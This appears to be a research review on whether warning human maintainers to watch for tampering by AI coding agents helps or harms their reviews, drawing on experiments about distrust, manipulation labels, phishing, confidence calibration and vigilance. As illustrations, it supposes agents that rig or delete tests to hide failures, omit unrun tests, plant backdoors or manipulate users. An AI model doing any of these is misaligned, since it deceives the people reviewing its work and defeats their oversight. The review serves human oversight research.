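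Of the participants, 238 saw a notice after the agent's third reply warning that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, a label marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic. People could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 talked to the same agent without the notice or labels.

Everyone rated how true a statement about their topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. People without labels moved 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with labels. After adjusting for topic, Smith and colleagues estimated the difference at 12.1 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 16. This is much stronger evidence of protection than the experiment with the dog provides.

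Because the agent was promoting harmful beliefs, moving less was the better outcome. But the experiment had no honest agent, so it can't show whether the labels helped people weigh the advice or led them to ignore it. A person who learns that an adviser is manipulative might discount a sound recommendation as heavily as a harmful one.

The labels were also better than a reviewer could expect in practice, since Smith and colleagues took them from the agent's own plan for each reply. Two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, and they agreed with each other only moderately. An AI model given the same task barely agreed with them. If people who study manipulation have this much trouble identifying it in a transcript, a maintainer with a general warning will often be unsure whether they have anything to report.

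People who saw the labels also rated the agent's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0 among people without labels. They considered the agent less ethical, reliable and capable, and its advice more biased and less accurate. Their willingness to act on the advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of the agent's ethics, so some people apparently trusted the agent less but were still willing to act on some of its advice.

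Smith and colleagues then told both groups what the agent had been trying to do. Both groups' opinions of the advice fell, but people who had seen the labels still rated it less favourably on all five questions, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. Everyone knew about the manipulation by then, so that knowledge alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps people without labels had already come to like the advice and didn't fully revise their opinion when they learned the truth. The labels might instead have led people to judge the advice more harshly than it deserved. The two groups may also not have received equally bad advice, because the agent was instructed to back off when someone resisted. An independent rating of the advice in each conversation would help decide between these explanations.

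Some of the distrust spread to other systems. Both groups came to trust AI assistants in general less, and people who had seen the labels showed a larger drop in the belief that such assistants have their users' best interests in mind. If maintainers react the same way, catching one agent in a trick could make them warier of another agent's honest work.

Suspicion may help reviewers judge the task itself when it leads them to recheck the content. In the group with labels, about 40% of people's messages to the agent, including those sent before the labels appeared, contained no pushback. Another 28% disputed the content of the advice, for example by questioning its logic or asking for sources, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives. People who disputed the content more often moved slightly less towards the agent's view, while challenging its motives had no reliable connection with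 which way people moved. These correlations are weak, and people who were hard to persuade may simply have argued more, but the results fit this idea. For example, a maintainer will learn more about a fix by asking whether its date calculation handles leap years than by asking the agent whether it is being honest.

### Bias with no false statement to find

Some manipulation is spread so thinly that there is no specific part to label. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social questions while an AI system offered text completions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, people's attitudes had moved towards the AI system's position, and most had not noticed the bias.

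The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that in the published research neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards made a difference. Most participants described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced". That may have been true of many individual suggestions, because a system can push people in one direction by choosing which reasonable suggestions to offer, and someone who checked each one for errors might find none.

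An agent could do the same to a maintainer by accurately describing the nine tests that passed and leaving out the one it never ran. A warning to watch for tampering would help only if it led the maintainer to ask what was missing, and a maintainer who ran all the tests anyway would not need the warning. The writers in these experiments were also composing their own arguments, so they were less detached from the suggestions than a reviewer is from someone else's code.

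### Teaching people which appeals to trust

Some training has improved how people respond to both honest and dishonest material. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught people to distinguish advertisements that used authority figures legitimately, such as by showing a real expert speaking about their own subject, from those that used them illegitimately. After the training, people found the advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate authorities more persuasive.

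In a second experiment, the resistance lasted beyond the session and extended to advertisements that people hadn't seen in training. In a third, the training worked best when it also convinced people that they were vulnerable to such advertisements themselves. Many people assume that only others fall for them, so they see little reason to apply what they have learned.

The general warning about misinformation lowered belief in true and false headlines alike, whereas this training gave people a reason to trust some advertisements as well as to distrust others. The training also used a more informative cue, since a real expert's opinion is better evidence about a product than an actor's. The emotional language in Pennycook and colleagues' headlines was much less useful for judging whether they were true.

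For maintainers, the equivalent would be to study legitimate changes to tests alongside rigged ones. A developer who changes what a function is supposed to return has to change the test that checks it, whereas an agent that deletes the check and leaves the function alone has probably hidden a failure. Maintainers who can tell these apart could approve the honest change with more confidence and look harder at the rigged one. They would still have to check the fix, because a developer with a good reason for changing a test can still get the date calculation wrong, just as a genuine expert can recommend a bad product.

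## When suspicion makes people reason better, and when it slows them down

A maintainer who suspects a trick may test a fix more thoroughly than usual and find an honest mistake in it. If this happened often, an instruction to watch for tampering would help reviewers judge changes better, even when nobody had tampered with them. The best support comes from experiments on distrust, which means expecting the worst of someone's motives. Suspicion, as Bobko defines it, means still being unsure about them.

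Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2008), in *The value of distrust*, treat distrust as a signal that the situation isn't normal and things may not be as they appear. People who feel safe do what usually works, while people who feel distrust avoid their routine methods because a deceiver could predict them. Distrust should therefore help when routine methods fail and hurt when they work.

A maintainer might review an agent's change by reading the description, comparing it with the edits and running the project's tests. For an honest change with good tests, this is quick and nearly always gives the right verdict, so a distrustful maintainer who checks everything from scratch gains little. But if the tests leave out a case that the fix gets wrong, this routine gives the wrong verdict, whether the agent left the case out on purpose or forgot it. Distrust could therefore help catch honest mistakes too.

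Schul and colleagues ran three experiments in which a preliminary task made some people distrustful. In two of them, people then tried to predict a series of events. In the third, they solved puzzles in which moving a matchstick corrects a false equation. Most people try changing the numbers, but some puzzles can be solved only by changing a plus or equals sign. The main finding was that distrust made people more sensitive to patterns they had no reason to expect. This supports the prediction that distrust can help reasoning. The predicted harm matters just as much to a project in which most changes are honest.

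### Trying to prove your own idea wrong

A 2004 experiment by the same three researchers suggests that distrust might do this by bringing opposites to mind. People normally recognise the word "transitory" faster if they have just seen its near-synonym "temporary". After seeing something that made them distrustful, they recognised "transitory" faster if they had just seen "permanent".

In *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz (2014) asked whether distrust also changes how people test their ideas. They used a puzzle that Wason devised in 1960, in which people are told that the numbers 2-4-6 follow a rule and have to work out what it is. Most people guess "add 2 each time" and test their guess with a series such as 8-10-12. The real rule is any three increasing numbers, so every series that goes up in twos fits it, and these tests make people surer of a wrong answer.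 To discover the real rule, they have to try a series that breaks their own guess, such as 8-10-18.

Maintainers can make the same mistake. A maintainer who thinks a date calculation works might try three ordinary dates, get correct results and approve the change. Trying 29 February would have been a better test, because it could have proved the maintainer wrong.

In one of Mayo and colleagues' experiments, 40 students looked at a man's face, supposedly for a memory test, and did Wason's puzzle while they waited. Half saw a trustworthy face, and half saw one with narrowed eyes that most of that group described as deceptive. The researchers left out two students who thought the trustworthy face looked deceptive. Each student wrote down a first guess at the rule and six series to test it, then gave a final answer after hearing which series fitted.

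| | Trustworthy face (18 people) | Untrustworthy face (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First guess was the obvious one | 14 | 20 |
| Tried at least one series that broke their guess | 3 | 12 |
| Found the rule | 1 | 6 |

The students who saw the untrustworthy face were more willing to test their ideas properly, but their ideas were no more original, since all 20 began with an obvious guess. The difference in how many students found the rule narrowly missed statistical significance.

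The experiment had no group that saw a neutral face or no face, so the trustworthy face may have made people careless, rather than the untrustworthy one making them careful. A larger study in the same paper hints at this. Mayo and colleagues measured how trusting 347 members of an Israeli online panel generally were, without showing them any faces, and 55% of them tried at least one series that broke their guess. That is close to the 60% who did so after seeing the untrustworthy face and far from the 17% who did so after seeing the trustworthy one, though the two samples differed in other ways. If the trustworthy face did make people careless, a watch instruction would do more for maintainers who trust an agent too much than for those who are already careful.

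In the panel, 69% of the least trusting quarter tried to disprove their guess, compared with 49% of a high-trust quarter. Those who tried were clearly more likely to find the rule (17%, compared with 1% of those who didn't). Yet the least trusting people did not find it reliably more often, because the expected difference is small. If 20 more people in every hundred try to disprove their guess, and trying raises the chance of success by 16 percentage points, only about three more in every hundred will find the rule. That difference is easy to miss with about 90 people in each quarter. Telling maintainers to watch for tampering could likewise improve how they test their ideas but hardly change how many faults they find.

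The least trusting people were no more likely than the others to think that the puzzle involved a trick, which suggests that distrust can make people question their own ideas as well as what others tell them. People can also question their ideas without becoming distrustful. Mayo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did better at Wason's puzzle when the experimenter told them to try to disprove their guess. An employer could similarly ask maintainers to "find an input that makes this fail" without mentioning deception.

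### How far to believe these experiments

The face experiment belongs to a line of research with a poor record, *social priming*, in which a small cue unrelated to the task supposedly changes how people think or act. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat such experiments as closely as possible. Of the 18 attempts whose team included one of the original researchers, 12 succeeded. None of the other 52 did, and their average effect was almost exactly zero.

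These figures concern social priming in general, so they don't prove the result with the faces wrong. They also don't apply to the experiment with "transitory", because Mac Giolla and colleagues excluded effects on how easily words come to mind. But a single experiment with 38 people needs an independent replication before anyone bases a review policy on it.

*It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2015) examines a less subtle cue, the trick questions that online surveys often include to catch people who aren't paying attention. For example, a long set of instructions may end by telling readers to ignore the question below it. Hauser and Schwarz suspected that such questions also teach people that there may be "more than meets the eye" in whatever comes next.

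In two online studies, some participants answered a trick question before a reasoning task and others answered it afterwards. The first study used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have a tempting wrong answer. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The second study used problems about probability. In both studies, people did better if the trick question came first.

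This is some of the best evidence that encountering a trick can improve reasoning on a separate problem. The trick question gave no information about bats, balls or probabilities, so it must have changed how people approached the problems. The improvement may not have come from the trickery, though, since any demanding question might have warmed people up. The later problems were also tricky and came from the same researchers, so participants had good reason to expect another trick.

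The benefit does not extend to everything people do after a trick question. Survey answers often depend on the order or form of the questions, because people settle for the first acceptable answer or read meaning into how the researcher asks. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016) found in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* that answering a trick question first did not reduce these effects. A maintainer who has just caught an agent in a trick might therefore work through a calculation more carefully but still be swayed by which part of the change they see first.

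Managers who mainly want careful reasoning may have better tools than suspicion. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (2022) compared techniques for making people think harder and found that training against common reasoning errors and paying for correct answers both worked relatively well. The training may have looked effective partly because it used problems like those in the test.

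### Contradictions and body language

Distrust probably helps more when people have concrete evidence to examine. Two sets of experiments on lie detection suggest this, although neither is strong on its own.

In *Distrust Facilitates Analytical Reasoning*, Ruffieux and Oswald had 60 students read two reports by dog owners whose dogs had bitten a person or another dog. One report was true and the other was falsified. During a word task before the reading, some of the students were shown the German word for "distrust" for 13 milliseconds. Of these students, 67% recognised the falsified report, compared with 37% of the others. About 90% of each group correctly believed the true report.

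Distrust did not lower the students' belief in the true report, which suggests that it made them better at telling the reports apart. If it had only moved their threshold for calling a report false, a shift large enough to raise detection from 37% to 67% would, on the usual signal detection assumptions, have lowered belief in the true report from 90% to about 70%. When asked for their reasons, the distrustful students mostly mentioned contradictions and consistency, whereas the others relied more on whether a report sounded plausible. But the experiment used only one report of each kind, and the improvement in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. It also relied on a word flashed too briefly to read, and independent teams have struggled to get results with cues of that kind.

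Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, found nearly the opposite. They had 93 students watch eight videos of people denying that they had stolen money. Half of the denials were true. Some students narrowed their eyes while watching and others widened them. Narrowing the eyes had made people less trusting in a small pilot study. The students rated how deceitful each person seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

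| | Average rating of liars | Average rating of truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Students with narrowed eyes | 3.27 | 4.15 |
| Students with widened eyes | 4.22 | 3.27 |

In a second experiment, 54 students each watched one silent video, and a third of them received no instructions about their eyes. Narrowing their eyes made students rate truth-tellers as more deceitful (5.31, compared with 3.63 without instructions) but did not reliably change their ratings of liars. Students who narrowed their eyes also mentioned more signs that people wrongly associate with lying, such as looking away, when they judged truth-tellers.

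The psychologist Timothy Levine doubted the explanation because people who rely on a sign unrelated to lying should score at chance, and these students scored below it. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, answer that people get one of the signs backwards, expecting liars to move their hands more when they actually move them less. They accept that an unmeasured factor may also have contributed. Levine's objection still seems good. In the first experiment, the students with widened eyes did surprisingly well at a task on which people usually score 54%, so perhaps both halves of the result exaggerate a smaller effect.

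The difference between the materials may matter more than the exact figures. Readers could compare the statements in the dog owners' reports with one another, while the silent videos showed little except body language. Code is more like the reports, and an agent's polite or hesitant tone is more like the videos. A distrustful maintainer is unlikely to learn whether a fix works by studying the tone of its commit message.

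### People who knew the study was about phishing

The most encouraging experiment is in *Phishing for the Truth* (Parsons, McCormac and colleagues, 2013), where 117 people role-played managing 50 emails. Some emails were genuine, and others were phishing, which means they posed as trustworthy messages to trick the reader. The researchers told half the participants that the study was about how well people identify phishing, and gave the others only the job of managing the emails.

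The informed participants handled phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide. Parsons and colleagues found that these participants had become better at telling phishing emails from real ones, rather than simply treating every email as phishing, and described the participants' approach as "more diligent".

Given the formula for the threshold, c, this implies that informed people may have handled genuine emails better than uninformed people or about as well, but probably not much worse. Suppose uninformed people treat 60% of phishing emails and 30% of genuine ones as phishing, and informed people treat 70% of phishing emails that way. If c is the same for both groups, informed people must treat only about 21% of genuine emails as phishing. If they treat 30% of genuine emails that way instead, c differs by only 0.14, which an experiment with 117 people could easily miss.

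This is a much better result than that of the general warning about misinformation, which lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. One reason may be that emails contain things to check, such as the sender's address and where a link leads. The extra time probably mattered too. As in the memory experiments, people may have slowed down on purpose, and here they could use the time to check those details. A participant who had to clear 50 emails in ten minutes might have gained much less.

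The main difficulty in applying this study to a maintainer's work is that its two jobs, spotting phishing and handling email, were so similar. Someone who recognises a phishing email also knows how to handle it, just as someone who finds a backdoor knows that the change shouldn't be merged. Telling people that the study was about phishing therefore largely told them what their main task was. The genuine emails show whether people raised false alarms, but the results don't cover anything comparable to the quality of a code fix, such as whether people dealt with urgent requests first.

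*Revealing the Hidden Effects of Phishing Emails* (2023) used a setup closer to a maintainer's two jobs. Participants played a personal assistant sorting the inbox of a boss on holiday into folders, then went through the emails again and classified each as phishing or not. The researchers didn't tell participants in advance that the study was about phishing, because earlier research had shown that telling them improves performance. If they had told half the participants, comparing how the two groups sorted the emails would have shown how the warning affected the main task.

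*Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?* (Pattinson, Jerram and colleagues, 2012) also reports that informed students managed phishing emails better, but it is not an independent replication, because the same team used the same kind of role play. *The design of phishing studies*, the team's later paper on the 117 participants, reports that performance varied greatly with the type of sender, which makes the benefit look less general. A warning might work well for emails from banks and badly for emails from delivery companies, and an average would hide the difference.

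Parsons and colleagues also found that people with formal training in information systems did worse overall. The researchers did not assign the training, so the training may not be the cause. Still, a project shouldn't assume that its most technically qualified maintainers will be the best at spotting tricks.

### Suspicious officers and difficult missions

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) links suspicion to worse performance. In its experiment, thirty-two air force officers ran an unmanned ground vehicle through eight simulated missions, and in some of them a cyberattack interfered with the vehicle. A monitoring system was supposed to alert the officer to attacks, but it sometimes missed them and sometimes raised false alarms. The more suspicious officers were, the worse they and the vehicle performed together, as measured by the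 quality and speed of the officers' decisions.

Gay and colleagues measured suspicion but did not assign it, so a difficult mission could have caused both the suspicion and the poor performance. When the system missed an attack, the vehicle misbehaved without explanation, and the officers became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their decisions also varied widely; 17.2% were less desirable than they should have been, and another 21.9% showed too much reliance on the system.

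An invented example shows how misleading the overall pattern can be. Suppose officers make 100 decisions in easy missions and 100 in hard ones.

| | Good decisions when suspicious | Good decisions when not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Easy missions | 10 of 10 (100%) | 86 of 90 (96%) |
| Hard missions | 52 of 80 (65%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All missions | 62 of 90 (69%) | 96 of 110 (87%) |

In this example, suspicious officers make better decisions in both kinds of mission but seem to do much worse overall, because most of the suspicion arises in hard missions. The real data may not look like this, but a negative relationship between suspicion and decision quality across all missions doesn't rule it out. To find out how suspicion affects decisions, the researchers would have to make some officers suspicious at random and give everyone the same missions.

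Gay and colleagues also measured performance in a way that penalizes suspicion. Suspicion involves extra thinking, which takes time, and slower responses lowered the score. A suspicious officer could therefore make an equally good decision and still appear to perform worse. That scoring is reasonable for a vehicle under attack, when seconds may matter, but a maintainer can usually spend five more minutes on a change with no consequence beyond the lost time.

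In the false-alert missions, officers received a warning when there was nothing to find. This is the experiment's closest match to asking reviewers to watch for tampering in clean work. An alert alone did not raise suspicion, and 95.3% of decisions in these missions were highly desirable. The officers could presumably see that the vehicle was behaving normally. This suggests that a warning does little harm if people can quickly check whether it applies, and that problems arise when something looks wrong and they can't find out why.

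### When to expect help and when to expect delay

Asking reviewers to watch for tampering is most likely to improve their work on the main task when the obvious answer is wrong and they can test it. A code fix that passes every existing test but fails on 29 February meets both conditions. The reviewer also needs enough knowledge to think of the extra test and enough time to run it.

If the obvious answer is right, the same instruction will mostly slow the maintainer down. That may still be acceptable, since a maintainer who runs an unnecessary test on a sound fix will normally approve it. The result is worse when no test can settle the matter. If an agent says that it chose a slower method "for reliability", a suspicious maintainer may doubt the reason, find nothing to confirm or refute it, and reject sound work or leave it undecided. Mayo, whose research supplied much of the case for distrust,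 has since argued that neither trust nor distrust alone is the best defence against disinformation, according to *Trust or distrust?* (2023), an article about that later work.

The result also depends on whether reviewers may decline to decide. *Influences of distrust (and trust) on decision making* (Schul and Peri, 2015) compared people who expected a source of information to help them with people who expected it to try to harm them. Those who expected harm were more accurate, but they were also more inclined not to decide. Some of the gain may therefore have come from avoiding the hard cases. Suppose a maintainer is right about 90% of 80 easy changes and 50% of 20 hard ones, which makes 82% overall. If a warning leads the maintainer to pass all the hard ones to a colleague, the maintainer's accuracy on the rest is 90%, although their judgement is no better than before.

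## Whether warned reviewers know how reliable they are

Passing hard changes to a colleague only helps if the maintainer can tell which ones are hard. If being told to watch for tampering makes the maintainer more confident in a wrong verdict, probably nobody will check it.

### Three ways a warning could change confidence

A warning could make reviewers less confident in every verdict, or more confident because looking for tricks feels like checking the work. It could also bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, so that they doubt the verdicts they are more likely to get wrong.

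Reviewers are better calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy more closely, so whether a general rise or fall in confidence improves calibration depends on where they start. Suppose a maintainer is always ten percentage points too confident. A warning that lowers their confidence by ten points on every verdict would improve their calibration, while raising their confidence would make it worse. But even with the improvement, they would be no better at choosing which verdicts to pass to a colleague, because they would still be least sure of the same ones.

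Average confidence can also move closer to accuracy while calibration gets worse. In this invented example, a maintainer gives 200 verdicts without a warning and 200 with a warning, on similar changes, and gets 140 right in each set.

| | Stated confidence | Number of verdicts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 100 | 80% |
| No warning | 70% | 100 | 60% |
| Warning | 90% | 100 | 60% |
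| Warning | 60% | 100 | 80% |

Average confidence falls from 80% to 75% while accuracy stays at 70%, so the maintainer's average overconfidence halves. But the averages don't show that the verdicts they are surest of are now right less often than the ones they doubt. The Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.265. This could happen if the warning made the maintainer doubt sound changes that looked slightly odd and feel sure of tidy ones that contained ordinary bugs but no sign of a trick.

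Losing trust in an agent is different from losing confidence in one's own verdict. The labels in Smith and colleagues' experiment lowered people's opinion of the agent's advice, but a maintainer who thinks less of an agent may feel less sure when approving its work and surer when rejecting it. Averaging confidence across approvals and rejections could hide both changes.

### Checks that could not have found the fault

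The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests how reviewers can feel they have checked something when they haven't. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Every function had to pass some automatic checks, and participants were told that these covered only basic functionality. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their final solution met all the requirements.

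They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 attempts with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5. Average confidence was similar in every task, although the success rate varied widely:

| What the function had to do | Silent defect fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | 8% | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | 25% | 4.08 |
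| Report the status of gym machines | 33% | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | 50% | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | 75% | 4.50 |

Only 11 or 12 people attempted each task with a silent defect, so the small differences in confidence mean little. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

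In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants went beyond the required checks, but in 23 of these the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would still have given the right total, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake. In five attempts, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

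A check that finds nothing should reassure a reviewer only as far as it would have exposed a fault. Let s be the share of work that is sound and k the chance that the check exposes a fault if there is one. If the check never raises a problem with sound work, then:

chance that the work is sound after a clean check = s / [s + (1 − s)(1 − k)]

Suppose 80% of changes are sound. If a check that would expose half of all faults finds nothing, the chance that the change is sound rises to 89%. If the check would expose only one fault in twenty, the chance rises to 81%. A search for tampering may expose ordinary bugs about as rarely as the second check. A maintainer who spends fifteen minutes looking for backdoors and finds none has good reason to be more confident that there is no backdoor, but hardly any to be more confident that the code calculates dates correctly. If the search makes the maintainer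 feel surer about the rest of the code anyway, the instruction to look for tampering will cause overconfidence about the main task.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when participants fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was less useful, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not reliably spend longer or run more tests. A project could therefore learn more by asking maintainers "did you check this more carefully than usual?" than by asking how sure they are.

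Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before the second three, though they did not vary whether participants were told to watch for tampering. One participant, who had failed a task despite expecting to do well, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. The share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while average confidence on those tasks barely changed (4.17 to 4.09), so participants were presumably less overconfident. But they still weren't much better at telling their good solutions from their bad ones. Their confidence averaged 4.22 when they fixed the defect and 3.94 when they missed it. Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

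*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment in which confidence was equally unhelpful. In it, 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what should be true at some point in a program. They were right about 74% of correct assertions and 49% of incorrect ones, but were about as confident in both cases. Adding plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit.

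### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Even a long, independent check can increase people's confidence in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants used a slider to show how likely they thought each one was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and moved the slider again. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final probabilities.

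The researchers told all participants that the model's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct. Half the participants also received a list of questions the model had suggested for checking its answer.

In both groups, people's confidence in the model's answer rose after the online research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers, so the research helped people tell right answers from wrong ones a little. But final accuracy was 74% without the suggested questions and 73% with them, no better than accepting every answer from the model.

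Some participants said they became more confident because they found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". By the formula for a clean check, that would be a good reason only if their research was likely to turn up a contradiction when the model was wrong. Experts who reviewed the suggested questions for the model's wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

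The notice about the model's accuracy was a mild warning. Participants might have trusted the model even more without it, but everyone received it, so the experiment can't show how it affected confidence. The notice also mentioned only errors, not tampering.

The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports an earlier experiment that did vary something likely to make people warier. In that experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, a weaker model. Half first read arguments that an AI model had written for both possible answers, and this half moved less towards GPT-3.5's preferred answer. The average shift would have taken someone who started out 50% confident in that answer to about 74%, compared with 83% for those who hadn't read the arguments. The people who read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions GPT-3.5 got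 wrong.

Yet their Brier scores were worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. Always saying 50% would score 0.25 on the scale used earlier, so these figures probably come from a version of the score that counts both answers, which doubles it. Recchia and colleagues explain that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the model was usually right, so the people who trusted it more gave better probabilities. They warn that the result may not hold under other conditions.

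The same could happen to a maintainer. If an agent's changes are nearly always sound, a warning that makes the maintainer less confident in every approval could improve their judgement of the few bad changes but worsen their calibration overall. Researchers should therefore measure calibration on a realistic mixture of sound and faulty work, or at least recalculate it to reflect such a mixture.

### Confidence in lie detection

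Kassin and Fong (1999), in *I'm Innocent!*, trained some of their 40 observers to detect deception from verbal and nonverbal signs, then had all of them watch videotaped interrogations of people who were lying or telling the truth. The trained observers were less accurate than the others, but they were more confident and cited more reasons for their judgements. People who are given a list of signs notice more things, and they may treat each one as evidence even if it has nothing to do with lying. A maintainer with a list of supposed signs of tampering could gain confidence in the same way.

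Experienced investigators show a similar pattern. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, asked prison inmates to confess on tape to their real crimes and to invent confessions to crimes they hadn't committed. Students and police investigators then judged ten confessions, half of them false, and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 10. Here the investigators' bias was to believe too many confessions, which Kassin and colleagues interpret as a tendency to presume guilt.

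In the first experiment, participants knew only that some of the confessions were true and others false. In a second, the researchers told new participants that exactly half were false, hoping to remove the investigators' bias. The table compares the people who watched the confessions on video:

| | Students, no figure given | Students, "half are false" | Investigators, no figure given | Investigators, "half are false" |
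|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 53% | 54% | 42% | 49% |
| False confessions believed | 50% | 46% | 74% | 53% |
| Average confidence | 6.2 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 7.0 |

The figure for false confessions is the closest thing here to a warning. It made investigators much less likely to believe false confessions, but they still did no better than chance. Kassin and colleagues' own comparison shows a small, statistically significant drop in confidence across the two groups, although they say in their summary that the figure did not lower it. The drop looks general. Investigators who had the figure were still more confident than students who didn't, but no more accurate.

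The comparison is between two experiments rather than randomly assigned groups, so differences between the participants may explain some of the change. In each experiment, the more confident participants tended to be slightly less accurate, though in the second, smaller experiment this could be due to chance.

Confidence is sometimes a better guide to accuracy. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* reports that among 22 interviewers, the more confident ones were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47. They could question the suspects, whereas Kassin's participants could only watch or listen, and that may have given them better evidence. But the correlation only compares interviewers with one another. It doesn't show whether any one interviewer can tell their right verdicts from their wrong ones, which a maintainer needs to do when deciding which changes to pass on.

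### A reminder to verify AI advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) is the most direct test of how a warning affects confidence in AI answers. In the study, 400 people answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time. The researchers made sure that about half the advice on the logic questions was wrong. For a randomly chosen quarter of participants, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

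On the logic questions, the reminder seemed to help people use the AI's advice more selectively. When their first answer differed from the advice, people who saw the reminder accepted correct advice 71% of the time (66% without it) and resisted wrong advice 56% of the time (44% without it). Among those who switched to the AI's answer after seeing the reminder, confidence rose less if that answer was wrong than if it was right. No other group reliably showed this better match between confidence and correctness.

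This is encouraging but weak evidence. The difference between right and wrong answers was statistically significant with the reminder and not without it, but Bo and colleagues did not report directly testing whether the reminder changed that difference. There were only two logic questions, the final answers were not reliably more accurate, and the estimates of chickpeas and jellybeans did not show the same benefit.

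Another group in the experiment resembled the invented maintainer whose average confidence fell while calibration got worse. The advice they saw had highlighting on the words the AI model was least certain about. At the end, they rated how much the advice had increased their confidence, and their ratings were lower than those of people who saw no highlighting. But on the logic questions, their confidence had risen more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

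The reminder didn't mention tampering or anyone's motives, and participants were taking advice rather than reviewing finished work. Nobody appears to have measured how asking reviewers to watch for tampering affects their confidence in their main verdict on AI work. To learn whether searching for tampering and finding none makes maintainers too sure that the code works, researchers would need to ask them separately how likely it is that the fix works and how likely it is that nobody tampered with it.

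## What happens over many reviews when tampering is rare

A maintainer who reviews twenty changes a week reviews about 1,000 a year. If one change in 1,000 involves tampering, the maintainer will see about one case a year. Few experiments use targets that rare.

When tampering is rare, most reports of it are wrong, even if reviewers never tire. Suppose 100 of 100,000 changes are tampered with, and reviewers report 80% of those and 5% of the 99,900 clean ones. They will report 80 tampered changes and 4,995 clean ones. About 1.6% of the reports are correct, so a security team that spends an hour on each report will spend about 63 hours for every real case.

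Reviewers can make their reports more trustworthy by demanding more evidence, but they then miss more tampering. Both reviewers in this table have the same sensitivity, with a d′ of about 2.5:

| | Reports readily | Reports reluctantly |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered changes reported | 80% | 46% |
| Clean changes reported | 5% | 0.5% |
| Real reports per 100,000 changes | 80 | 46 |
| False reports per 100,000 changes | 4,995 | 500 |
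| Share of reports that are real | 1.6% | About 8% |

An organisation that worries more about missing a backdoor than about wasting hours may prefer the first reviewer. But a reviewer who is repeatedly told that their reports were wrong has good reason to become more like the second.

### Detection during a long watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to report the jump. They caught about 85% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 75% in the second, with little further decline over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*.

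Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during a long watch. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that repeating an instruction to watch for tampering may not keep it effective. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since Mackworth's work.

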